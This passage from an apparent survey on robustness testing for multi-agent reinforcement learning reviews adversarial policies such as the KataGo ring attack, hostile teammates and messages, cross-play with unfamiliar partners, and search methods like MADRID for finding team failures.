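The choice of attack also changes how much retraining seems to help. Ahmed trained two new policies to withstand perturbations, and they had success rates of 59.2% and 77.5% in their worst tests. The better one's rate was 75 points higher than the original policy's in its worst test. Under PGD with five starts and a limit of 0.20, the better policy succeeded 82.5% of the time, only 10 points more than the original.

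## What happens when another agent or a message is faulty or hostile?

Attacks on observations assume that someone can alter what an agent perceives. An attacker without that access may still be able to act in the same environment, for example by driving next to an autonomous car or taking over one robot in a team. This attacker influences the other agents only through its own behaviour, so they receive only observations that can really occur. The objection about impossible inputs, such as a unit that is 5% Zealot, therefore does not apply.

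### Training an opponent against a frozen policy

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, introduced the basic method for two-player games. They freeze the policy under test and train an opponent to beat it. Because the frozen policy no longer changes, the opponent can treat it as part of the environment, and the game becomes an ordinary single-agent learning problem with the transition function

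T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν), where a_ν is drawn from π_ν(· | s).

Here a_α is the adversary's action and π_ν is the frozen policy. The adversary must be able to play many games against the frozen policy, but it doesn't need access to that policy's weights or gradients. The measured loss is the difference between the adversary's win rate and a normal opponent's win rate.

Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries to beat simulated robots. The robots had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps, while each adversary trained for 20 million time steps. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. The normal blocker won 47% of the time, and an adversary playing as the blocker won 86% of the time. The adversary never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner's policy responded with poor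 actions.

Two controls help explain this result. First, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time but lost 78% of its games to the normal blocker. The adversary was therefore winning by changing what the runner saw rather than by physically blocking it. Second, opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner. In a penalty shootout, however, the same two kinds of opponent won 30% to 50% of the time against some policies, so much of an adversary's success there could come from behaving in ways the policy had not seen before.

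The method doesn't always succeed. In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. Kneeling worked well against one of three policies but did worse than a normal opponent against the other two.

### Superhuman Go programs

In the clearest case, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

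KataGo searches ahead before each move, and it plays better with more "visits", or steps of search. At 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players, yet the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search helped somewhat, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits.

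One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. KataGo's weakness is therefore a general error in evaluating ring-shaped groups. Years of play against strong opponents had not exposed it because such opponents do not play this way.

#### How the defences fared

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring trick was under way. The original adversary soon lost all 50 games against an updated network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

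In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against newly trained adversaries. The first was KataGo's own defence, which by then included more positions. The second was nine rounds of training an adversary to beat the program and the program to beat the adversary. The third was a new Go program trained with a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, because some suspected that convolution caused the weakness.

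| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (network of December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (network of May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of these adversaries used a new variant of the ring trick. The one that won 91% of its games exploited a different flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. Training this adversary took only 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

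The defences still made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096, and the program from the nine-round scheme lost a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. But each new adversary required another round, and finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the results do not show how later versions of KataGo would perform.

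Testers should train a new adversary after a policy is retrained, because a high score against the old one shows only that the policy has learned to handle that opponent. They should also report how much training the new adversary received, since failing to find a successful adversary in a short search is little evidence that the policy is robust.

### When the hostile agent is a teammate

Gleave and colleagues limited their study to zero-sum games because, in a collaborative setting such as driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable. Unlike opponents in Go, team members depend on one another's help, so when one turns hostile, as with the traitor in MARLSafe, part of the measured loss may come from having one fewer useful member.

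An early approach was to vary how many team members are hostile. *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Phan et al., 2020) divides the agents in simulated factories into protagonists, which pursue the team's goal, and antagonists, which try to prevent it. The tester sets the share of antagonists. Training both groups together prepares the protagonists for failures, and the trained antagonists can then be used to test other teams. (Phan and colleagues call this resilience, but it is robustness in the sense used here, because the antagonists remain present.) The difficulty of the test also depends on whether an antagonist holds an essential role, like robot 1 in the lifting task.

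In the adversarial minority influence attack, a hostile teammate learns to influence the other agents' actions as much as possible, while a second learned policy picks the harmful actions to steer them towards. The attack worked in StarCraft, on simulated robots with several controllers, and on a swarm of real robots.

In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object that this work does not show whether the team fails because the adversary misleads it or because it has lost a member. In their own experiments, making one member act at random was enough to raise the failure rate sharply.

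### Attacks on cooperation

The Wolfpack attack targets the way teammates compensate for each other. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, allow the adversary to replace the actions of several agents for a few steps. Its objective is to lower the joint Q-value. The attack works as follows:

1. Choose one agent at random and replace its action with the one that has the lowest joint Q-value.
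2. Calculate how a training update in response to this loss would change the Q-values of each teammate, and select the agents whose action probabilities would change most. These are the presumed helpers.
3. Replace the helpers' actions in the same way for the next three steps.

A separate network predicts upcoming states so that the attack can begin when it will do the most damage. The second step finds helpers only indirectly. Its calculation identifies agents that would learn to respond to the loss, but a frozen policy receives no training updates, so these may not be the agents that actually help.

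Lee and colleagues tested QMIX teams on six SMAC maps. The average win rate was 98.7% without an attack, 78.6% under random attacks, 69.6% under an evolved set of attackers that each target one agent, and 39.4% under the Wolfpack attack.

Part of this advantage comes from the budget, which counts the steps under attack but not the number of victims. Wolfpack could control three of eight Marines at once, while the evolved attackers controlled one. Lee and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on two maps, choosing the same number of helpers at random and randomising the timing. This did less damage than the full attack, so the selection does contribute something. On the map with three Stalkers against three Zealots, the evolved attackers did more damage than Wolfpack, with win rates of 72.4% under the evolved attackers and 84.4% under Wolfpack.

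*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026 by largely the same group, describes an attack that ignores the reward. It splits the team into two groups and tries to reduce the mutual information between them, which measures how much the behaviour of one group reveals about the other. The adversary controls both observations and actions:

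- **Observations.** It sets to zero the features that carry the most information about the other group's actions. These turn out to be mainly the features that show where the other group is, so the two groups can no longer see each other.
- **Actions.** With a set probability, it replaces the actions of the smaller group with those least connected to what the larger group is doing. In combat, this usually means retreating.

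The table shows the percentage of games that ordinary QMIX teams won in these later tests.

| Team | No attack | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines | 96 | 39 | 0 |
| 3 Stalkers | 99 | 67 | 6 |
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 98 | 39 | 3 |
| 8 Marines | 93 | 15 | 7 |
| 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 99 | 53 | 19 |
| 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 99 | 30 | 0 |

Wolfpack acts for a few steps per game, while the interaction-breaking attack can act throughout, so the last two columns do not show which attack chooses its perturbations better. For the three smallest teams, the published settings imply that the interaction-breaking attack replaces every action of one unit.

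The damage also depends on how much the task requires agents to see each other. In a foraging game with ten agents, the interaction-breaking attack lowered the success rate from 97% to 56%, a much smaller drop than in most of the battles.

### Attackers outside the team

Wolfpack and the interaction-breaking attack need detailed access to the team. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) instead considers an outsider that controls opposing agents and sees only part of the environment. Learning one policy for every situation is difficult when the tested agents keep moving in and out of view, so SUB-PLAY divides the problem into smaller games according to what the adversary can see, learns a policy for each, and shares experience among them. The attack succeeded under several kinds of limited observation, so hiding the full state from opponents is not a sufficient defence.

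Peng and colleagues attack through a neutral third party. Their adversary controls extra units or cars that can influence the tested agents only through the shared environment. It does not have access to the agents' reward, so it is rewarded when they suffer damage or are delayed. During an episode, it has only its own partial observations. Afterward, it receives the tested agents' outcome, and a recurrent network estimates how much each step contributed to it.

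In StarCraft, neutral Marines lowered the win rate of an eight-Marine team from 95% to 8%, and the win rate of a mixed team of ten from 96% to 0%. In a driving simulator, three adversarial cars lowered the success rate of three tested cars on a highway from 100% to 12%. At an intersection with one tested car, the success rate fell from 72% to 28%.

These figures compare the attack with no attack. A control like the limp and random opponents used by Gleave and colleagues would show how much of the loss comes from the presence of unfamiliar units alone. The driving results could also be explained by cars blocking every lane, which would stop any driver.

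Retraining raised one team's win rate under attack from 0% to 80% but lowered its win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. The paper's text and table give different maps for this result. In a duel between single Marines, an existing defence for two-player games kept the win rate at 82%. That rate fell to 38% after Peng and colleagues changed the number of adversaries and retrained them, much as new adversaries had overcome the defences in Go.

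### False and lost messages

Some teams learn to exchange messages, usually lists of numbers whose meaning develops during training. A hostile agent can then do harm while its actions look normal. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, model this with agents that keep their original policies for acting and communicating but alter each message before sending it. An altered message is either

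m + δ or (1 − ω)m + ωδ,

where m is the original message, δ is the adversary's addition and ω is its weight. A network learns to choose δ from the agent's own history and the messages it has received, with the aim of minimising the team's return. The other agents do not know who is malicious, and the malicious agents do not coordinate with each other.

The attack's training objective subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the original message and the altered one, but sets no hard limit on that distance. The adversary will therefore make a large, conspicuous change if it does enough damage. A tester who uses this method should report how large the changes were, because the penalty's weight alone does not limit their size.

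Xue and colleagues found that many leading communication methods were vulnerable to false messages. Their defence is a filter that estimates which messages are false and tries to reconstruct the originals. An adversary trained against the filter can learn to evade it, so they train the two in turn, aiming for a filter that performs well even against the strongest adversary. Each new adversary learns to beat the current mixture of filters, and each new filter learns to withstand the current mixture of adversaries.

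When a test drops a message, it has to give the receiver something in its place. Suppose robot 2 sends robot 3 a 1 for "I will lift" and a 0 for "I will wait". If the test replaces a lost message with 0, the loss looks exactly like "I will wait". Repeating the last message or adding a flag for "nothing received" would create different tests, and a policy could pass one and fail another. The pattern of losses also matters. If each message has an independent 10% chance of being lost, the chance that five given messages in a row are all lost is 1 in 100,000. Radio interference often lasts for many steps, so a realistic test also needs long runs of lost messages.

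Dropping messages at random can also fail to reveal that a team depends on a few channels. If four agents have 12 one-way channels and only one is critical, blocking a channel at random hits the critical one once in 12 tries on average. *Robust Multi-Agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that training often concentrates communication in a small number of channels, and that damage to the critical ones can make the whole team fail. Its method, DMAC, trains an adversary to find and block these channels, then retrains the team under that attack so that the agents learn to use others.

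### What could any team have achieved?

No team can withstand every possible traitor, so a low score under attack is best judged by its regret, the shortfall from a reference. The natural baseline here is the best return that the remaining agents could guarantee:

B(C) = max over π_R, min over π̂_C, of J(π_R, π̂_C).

Here C is the set of hostile agents, π̂_C is their policy, and π_R is the policy of the remaining agents. The tested team's regret is B(C) minus the team's worst-case return against the same hostile agents.

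In the lifting task, B is 0 when robot 1 is hostile. When robot 3 is hostile and can only refuse to lift, B is 10, which a team in which every robot always lifts would earn. A team in which robot 2 has learned to leave the work to robot 3 would also earn 10 in normal conditions, but it would earn 0 when robot 3 is hostile, so its regret would be 10.

This baseline assumes that the remaining agents know who is hostile, which they may not. Suppose a robot has to leave through one of two doors and only one is open. One teammate reports that the left door is open, another reports that the right one is, and one of them is lying. If the robot knows who is lying, it can always earn the full reward of 10, but if it doesn't know and either teammate is equally likely to be lying, no policy can average more than 5. A team that averages 5 has then done as well as its information allows, yet this baseline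 gives it a regret of 5. Testers should state whether their baseline assumes that the agents know who is hostile.

The exact baseline is usually impossible to find, but the best result of any known policy is a lower bound on it. The tests of the interaction-breaking attack provide such bounds because they covered nine training methods. One method, IBAL, trains the team against this attack and had the highest win rate in every cell of the last two columns below. The tests also included games in which one randomly chosen unit was disabled.

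| Team | QMIX, one unit disabled | Best method, one unit disabled | Best method, interaction-breaking attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines | 0% | 25% | 78% |
| 3 Stalkers | 5% | 94% | 92% |
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 0% | 82% | 79% |
| 8 Marines | 13% | 87% | 88% |
| 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 81% | 99% | 91% |
| 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 51% | 93% | 89% |

Disabling one Marine in the eight-Marine team cut the QMIX team's win rate by about 80 percentage points, from 93% to 13%. Seven Marines can win at least 87% of the time, so at least 74 of those points come from how the QMIX policies respond to losing a teammate.

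For the three smallest teams, disabling a unit (first column) did about as much damage to QMIX as the earlier interaction-breaking attack, so a tester could have found the weakness with a much simpler test. For the two large mixed teams, the attack did far more damage than disabling a unit.

The results for three Marines show why the baseline has to come from the same perturbation as the test. Under the interaction-breaking attack, the QMIX team won no games but IBAL won 78%, so the attack was survivable and the QMIX team's losses reflect its own policies. With one Marine disabled, no method won more than 25% of its games, so using that test as the baseline could have made the QMIX team's losses look unavoidable. A Marine under hostile control apparently does less harm than a missing one, perhaps because the enemy still spends time shooting at it.

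The 78% bound applies only to this attack. The interaction-breaking adversary tries to disconnect the two groups rather than make the team lose, so a traitor trained directly to cause defeats might reduce even the best policy's win rate further.

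## How does a policy cope with partners it has never met?

A new teammate can ruin a team's performance without being faulty or hostile. Suppose one training run in the lifting task produces team A, in which robots 1 and 2 lift while robot 3 waits. Another run produces team B, in which robots 1 and 3 lift while robot 2 waits. Both teams earn 10. But if an operator combines robot 2 from team B with robot 3 from team A, both wait and the crate stays on the floor.

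Each team's division of work is a convention. It succeeds because the teammates share it, and a different convention would have worked equally well. Agents usually learn by self-play, training only with copies of themselves or with the same teammates throughout. Self-play rewards any convention that works within the team, so separate runs often settle on different ones. This is a robustness fault even without an attacker, because success depends on an arbitrary detail of training that does not show up in the team's own scores. The fault appears when someone replaces one robot, mixes robots from two manufacturers or adds a person to the team.

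### Cross-play

Cross-play measures this fault by combining agents from separate training runs. The table adds a third team, C, in which all three robots lift. Robot 1 lifts in every team, so the result depends only on which teams robots 2 and 3 come from.

| | Robot 3 from A (waits) | Robot 3 from B (lifts) | Robot 3 from C (lifts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 2 from A (lifts) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Robot 2 from B (waits) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
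| Robot 2 from C (lifts) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The self-play score is the average of the diagonal, or 10. The cross-play score is the average of the other six entries, or 8.3. These averages describe the training method. To judge one frozen team, a tester can average the off-diagonal entries in its row and column, which gives 7.5 for A and B and 10 for C, although all three teams have the same self-play score.

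Training can even favour the choice that is less compatible with new partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so agents from separate runs match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 if they both chose the tenth lever, the only one with a distinct reward.

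Hu and colleagues define zero-shot coordination as the problem of finding a training method whose separately trained agents can cooperate the first time they meet. Ad hoc teamwork is broader, because the teammates may be human or trained by any method.

Hu and colleagues ran their main test in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and exchange a limited number of hints. Agents trained by a leading self-play method scored 23.97 out of a possible 25 with their training partners, but 2.52 in cross-play with new partners. In one case, an agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Their proposed method, Other-Play, shuffles the colour labels separately for each agent during training so that such codes stop working. It raised the cross-play score to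 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable.

A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores suggests that agents are compatible, but not that they perform the task well. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that one method scored 38 in self-play and 43 in cross-play in an Overcooked kitchen where ordinary self-play reached 200.

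Error bars on cross-play scores also need to account for pairs that share a training run, because those pairs are not independent. Eight runs make 28 pairs, and three weak runs would affect 18 of them. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, therefore count each run in only one pair when they estimate the error. They also asked whether runs that differ only in their random seed can stand in for independently written implementations. For the Other-Play training method in Yokai, a cooperative card game, cross-play scores averaged 4.89 within an implementation and 4.85 between implementations. This supports the usual practice of varying only the seed, though only for one method in one game and after they excluded 11 of the 22 implementations for weak self-play.

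### Clashing conventions and unfamiliar situations

Agents can score poorly in cross-play even when their conventions do not clash. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered or even-numbered bulb, depending on the pet. Bob can always identify the pet from whether the bulb's number is odd or even, so the two need no convention. Yet agents trained as Bob failed with new partners because they had learned only the bulbs used by the Alice they trained with.

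Gessler and colleagues tested how much of the problem in Overcooked has this cause. They recorded the situations that arose when agents from different runs played together, then trained agents starting from those situations, still only in self-play.

| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Cross-play | With added situations: self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
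| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations cause most of the gap. The results support this better in Forced Coordination, where the gap fell from 61 to 8, than in Coordination Ring, where it fell from 118 to 71. The added situations came from pairings within the group of agents being tested, so the improvement may not extend to other partners.

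The gap between self-play and cross-play scores can also vary for the same kitchen and similar algorithms. In Forced Coordination, Kang and colleagues also got a self-play score of about 200 from a standard algorithm of the same family, but their cross-play score was 10, not 138. Training settings may explain the difference. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) reports that cross-play performance depends heavily on the entropy bonus, a training reward for keeping action choices random.

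### Unit tests for collaborative agents

An average score does not show whether a policy fails because of the situation or because of the partner. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, had separated the two by borrowing unit tests from software engineering. Each of their tests puts an Overcooked agent in a specific situation and checks whether it does the right thing within a time limit. The suite covers ten kinds of situation in three categories:

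- **Robustness to states.** The right response is roughly the same whoever the partner is. For example, someone has left a finished soup on the counter, and the agent should deliver it.
- **Robustness to partners.** The right response depends on the partner. For example, the partner insists on delivering a soup and the agent is in the way, so it should move.
- **Robustness to partners with memory.** The agent needs to remember what the partner has been doing. For example, the partner has stopped moving, so the agent should take over its tasks.

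Knott and colleagues wrote the tests by first listing unusual situations, discarding those where the right response was unclear, and turning the rest into cases where a person could easily see what to do. They then watched trained agents and played with them to find more weaknesses. Each test has several versions with different positions for the cooks and objects, because a learned policy may pass one version and fail another. The score is the share of successes over 50 attempts.

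As a check, they tested a hand-built planner that reasons about its partner's goals. At its most capable settings, it passed 86% of the state tests, 95% of the partner tests and 75% of the memory tests. Since the planner keeps almost no memory of past play, many of the memory tests must be passable without remembering the partner.

Knott and colleagues then used the suite to compare ways of training agents in four new kitchens. The baseline agent trained with one model that imitated recorded human play. The alternatives changed the training partner, the number of partners or the starting situations. The table compares the test scores with the average reward agents earned with 20 new partners, half of them imitation models and half planners.

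| Change in training | Unit-test scores | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start episodes from situations in human games | Rose in almost every category | Unchanged or lower |
| One planner as partner instead of one imitation model | Rose for states, but not for partners | Nearly the same |
| Twenty imitation models instead of one | Rose | Rose |
| Twenty planners instead of one | Mostly unchanged or lower | Mostly unchanged or lower |
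| Ten of each instead of twenty imitation models | About the same | Rose clearly |

No trained agent scored above 65%. The scores and the average reward differ most clearly for starting from human situations, where the reward alone would have suggested that the change was useless or harmful. The mixed group in the last row shows the opposite problem. Its reward was higher probably because the new partners were the same mixture of types. The whole increase came from one of the four kitchens.

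Among the training partners, a planner fitted to human play passed 81% of the state tests, while the best imitation models passed 21%. Their average rewards were much closer, at 77.7 and 71.8. The imitation models cooked well in familiar situations but often could not use a soup or an onion left in an unusual place.

### Suites of held-out partners

Another approach is to test a policy with many partners that its developers could not use in training. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced Melting Pot, which allows unlimited training in the test environment but withholds the background population that the agents will meet there. The score is the average return of the tested agents only. According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), keeping the environment familiar isolates the effect of unfamiliar individuals.

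A policy may score low with an unfamiliar teammate because the teammate is incompetent. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, therefore divides each agent's return by the return that the best known partner earns with the same teammate. An agent that earns 60 where the best known partner earns 80 scores 0.75. The library's teammates for Overcooked and a foraging game include hand-written, trained and human-derived policies. As with regret, the reference value is hard to obtain. Some tested agents did better than the supposed best partners, so the developers raised those reference values.

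In the library's benchmark, which gave each training method the same amount of training, no method was best everywhere. An older method that trains with partners from different runs and stages of learning was surprisingly competitive with newer ones. This suggests that earlier comparisons had not tuned all the methods equally well.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained human-like Hanabi partners on more than 147,000 games from an online site for their *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They keep these partners on a server and allow each entrant one run of 1,000 games, so developers cannot tune their agents to the test. In the original two-player results, off-belief learning, which discourages agents from reading private codes into their partners' moves, averaged 21.04 points. Other-Play averaged 13.91 with a median of 19, because it usually cooperated well but sometimes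 failed badly. Ordinary self-play averaged 10.16.

### Where scores stand in late 2026

The newest results come from policies that language models write as computer programs. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model up to two hours to write a program, test it in self-play and revise it. The finished program plays without calling the model again, so a tester can treat it as a frozen policy.

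These programs did especially well in OvercookedV2, which Gessler and colleagues designed to make clashing conventions matter more. In one kitchen where partners must establish a convention during the game, the best of four earlier methods averaged 6 in cross-play, while programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 172. A frozen policy can therefore adapt to a partner if it has memory and has learned or been programmed to use it.

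The Hanabi results show why one set of partners is not enough. In the table, the human-data partners are the bots from the 2025 challenge. The rule-based partner follows H-group conventions, a published set of strategies popular with online players.

| Policy | Self-play | Cross-play between runs | Human-data partners | Rule-based partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
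| Self-play with high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by a GPT-6 Astra program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Raising the entropy bonus almost eliminated the gap between self-play and cross-play but did not improve play with human-like partners. The policies from separate runs had become compatible with one another but had not learned how people play. Similarly, off-belief learning and the first Fable program scored about the same with the partners built from human data but differed by almost 10 points with the rule-based partner.

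The policies in the last two rows drew on a written description of the conventions, so their results do not quite measure how a policy copes with a stranger. Even the first Fable program may have benefited from prior knowledge of conventions. When Chirra and colleagues tested four models' recall of the H-group conventions, the models earned 83% to 89% of the points. Such shared knowledge may also help separately written programs cooperate with each other.

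### Tests with people

Few studies check these rankings with people. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play Hanabi with two agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with a self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed, so its cross-play score was a poor guide to how well it played with people.

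Kang and colleagues tested seven methods in five Overcooked kitchens with 40 people, who weren't told which method controlled their partner. Their own method trains an agent with partners that have learned to avoid certain states and so must find other ways to do the job. It had the highest score in every kitchen and the fewest collisions per delivery. It also had the best cross-play in all four kitchens in their main comparison, so here the method with the best cross-play was also the one that worked best with people. In a third study, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), 119 people played a cooking game, and an agent that inferred its partner's strategy scored higher than two other agents.

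There is still little evidence on how well cross-play rankings predict coordination with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test this directly, and describes a planned study with 100 participants. Small human studies are also limited. Knott and colleagues turned to unit tests partly because people varied so much in early trials that a useful comparison would have needed a huge sample, which might still have missed rare behaviour.

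### Written tests or sampled partners?

A failed unit test identifies a fault that a developer can act on, such as "does not move out of the way of a partner carrying soup". The test can also correspond directly to a requirement. An average score over sampled partners does not show what went wrong or whether it matters.

Ten kinds of situation cover very little of what can happen in a kitchen, and they include only problems that the authors thought of. Automatic search can supply more situations, though someone still has to define the right response to each. Discarding unclear cases also leaves out those in which conventions clash. If a partner is standing empty-handed, for example, fetching an onion or a dish may be equally sensible, and the right choice depends on what the partner does next.

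Sampled partners can cover these cases, but only to the extent that the method used to generate them produces different conventions. A hundred partners from one algorithm may behave much like one another. Chirra and colleagues add that even a diverse, held-out group need not resemble the partners an agent will actually meet. A tester should therefore use partners from several sources and report the results for each source, including those with the worst partner.

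Testers can also combine the two approaches. When a sampled partner exposes a failure, the tester can find the moment where cooperation broke down and turn it into a unit test. If several responses would be reasonable, the test can check the joint result instead of one agent's action, for example that either robot 2 or robot 3 lifts.

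## How are failures found when nothing is attacked?

Agents can fail as a team even when their sensors are accurate, their motors work and their teammates are the ones they trained with, if an episode starts in a situation that training did not prepare them for. For example, two warehouse robots may meet head-on in a narrow aisle and each wait for the other to back up. To find such failures, a tester searches through starting states. In each test case, the tester runs the frozen policies from one of these states and checks the result against a failure threshold.

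The baseline is random testing, which draws starting states from the same distribution as ordinary episodes. It needs no access to the policies' internals and gives an unbiased estimate of how often the team fails, but it is slow to find rare failures. A guided search can find failures faster, but it favours starting states where failure is more likely, so its failure rate doesn't show how often the team would fail in ordinary use.

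### Genetic search

A genetic search uses the results of earlier episodes to choose later ones. Gross and colleagues use a simple version that looks for starting positions with the lowest possible return:

1. Draw 200 random sets of starting positions and run an episode from each.
2. Keep the two sets with the lowest returns as parents.
3. Create 200 new sets by taking each coordinate from one parent or the other, then shifting about one coordinate in ten.
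4. Repeat until the budget of 1,000 episodes runs out.

The researchers ran this search 25 times on each team. When four agents in Simple Spread shared one network, 27.2% of episodes failed, compared with 5.0% under random testing. With six agents, 5.2% failed, so the search barely helped.

A weakness of this search is that it controls only the agents' starting positions, while the environment redraws the rest of the starting state for every episode. In Simple Spread with two agents, the agents' starting positions explain only 7% of the variance in return. The parents may therefore have scored badly mainly because of unlucky draws, which their offspring do not inherit.

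A search for low returns also can't distinguish bad decisions from difficult starts. Any Simple Spread team will score worse if its agents start far from the landmarks, so the search may move towards situations that are hard for any team instead of those the tested team handles badly.

### MADRID: varied situations with high regret

MADRID addresses this problem by searching for situations with high regret, where regret is the shortfall from a reference policy. It keeps a varied collection of these situations so that one severe weakness does not crowd out the others. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) applied it to TiZero, a team that had learned the full eleven-a-side game in Google Research Football over 45 days of large-scale training.

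Each situation consists of the positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and files each situation under the cell that contains the ball. It keeps a separate grid for each of 51 reference policies, which are 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and the game's three built-in bots. The archive therefore has 8,160 places, each for the highest-regret situation found so far with that ball position and reference policy. The search works as follows:

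1. Place some random situations in the archive.
2. Pick a stored situation and shift the players and the ball by small random amounts.
3. Play from the new situation for up to 128 steps, stopping if either side scores. Do this four times with the reference policy against TiZero and four times with TiZero against itself.
4. Estimate the regret from the results.
5. Store the new situation if its place in the archive is empty or holds one with lower regret.

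The regret estimate is

V(π_ref, π_T) − V(π_T, π_T),

where π_T is TiZero and V is the average result for the first team named, counting 1 for a goal scored, −1 for a goal conceded and 0 for no goal. Suppose the reference policy scores in three of its four games and the other has no goal, while TiZero in the same position scores once, concedes once and has two games without a goal. The regret is 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. The best possible policy would do at least as well as the reference, so the true regret can only be higher, apart from sampling error.

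In random situations, the average regret was slightly below zero, so TiZero did a little better than the reference policies. In about 90% of the situations MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero, and in about 70% it scored against TiZero. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried a version of MADRID that kept the archive but drew every new situation at random. It did nearly as well at first but then fell behind, which indicates that modifying earlier situations helped.

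They identified eleven weaknesses by watching the worst cases:

- **In attack**, TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles, shot while sprinting and hesitated before shooting. It also failed to pass to better-placed teammates and gave up on balls it could have reached first.
- **In defence**, its players always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so a slow-moving opponent could walk past three defenders. They also took poor routes towards attackers.
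- **In general play**, it sometimes shot into its own goal, ran back and forth with the ball for no purpose, or sent the whole team back towards its own goal while a lone attacker had the ball near the other one.

The regret figures are less reliable than these observations because the game is partly random and MADRID keeps the highest of many noisy estimates. Suppose two equally good policies each score half the time from some position and never concede. Over four games each, the estimated regret has a 14% chance of reaching 0.5 by luck. Across 30 such positions, there is about a 99% chance that at least one estimate reaches 0.5. A tester should therefore rerun the stored situations with new random seeds before reporting their regret.

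The search also takes a lot of computing time. A run of 5,000 iterations took about 8.5 days on one graphics processor. If each of the 51 reference policies needed its own run for each of the three random seeds, the total would be about 1,300 processor-days. A tester with less computing power could use fewer reference policies, preferably those from late in TiZero's training, since they exposed the largest regret.

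### MASTest: variety among individuals and teams

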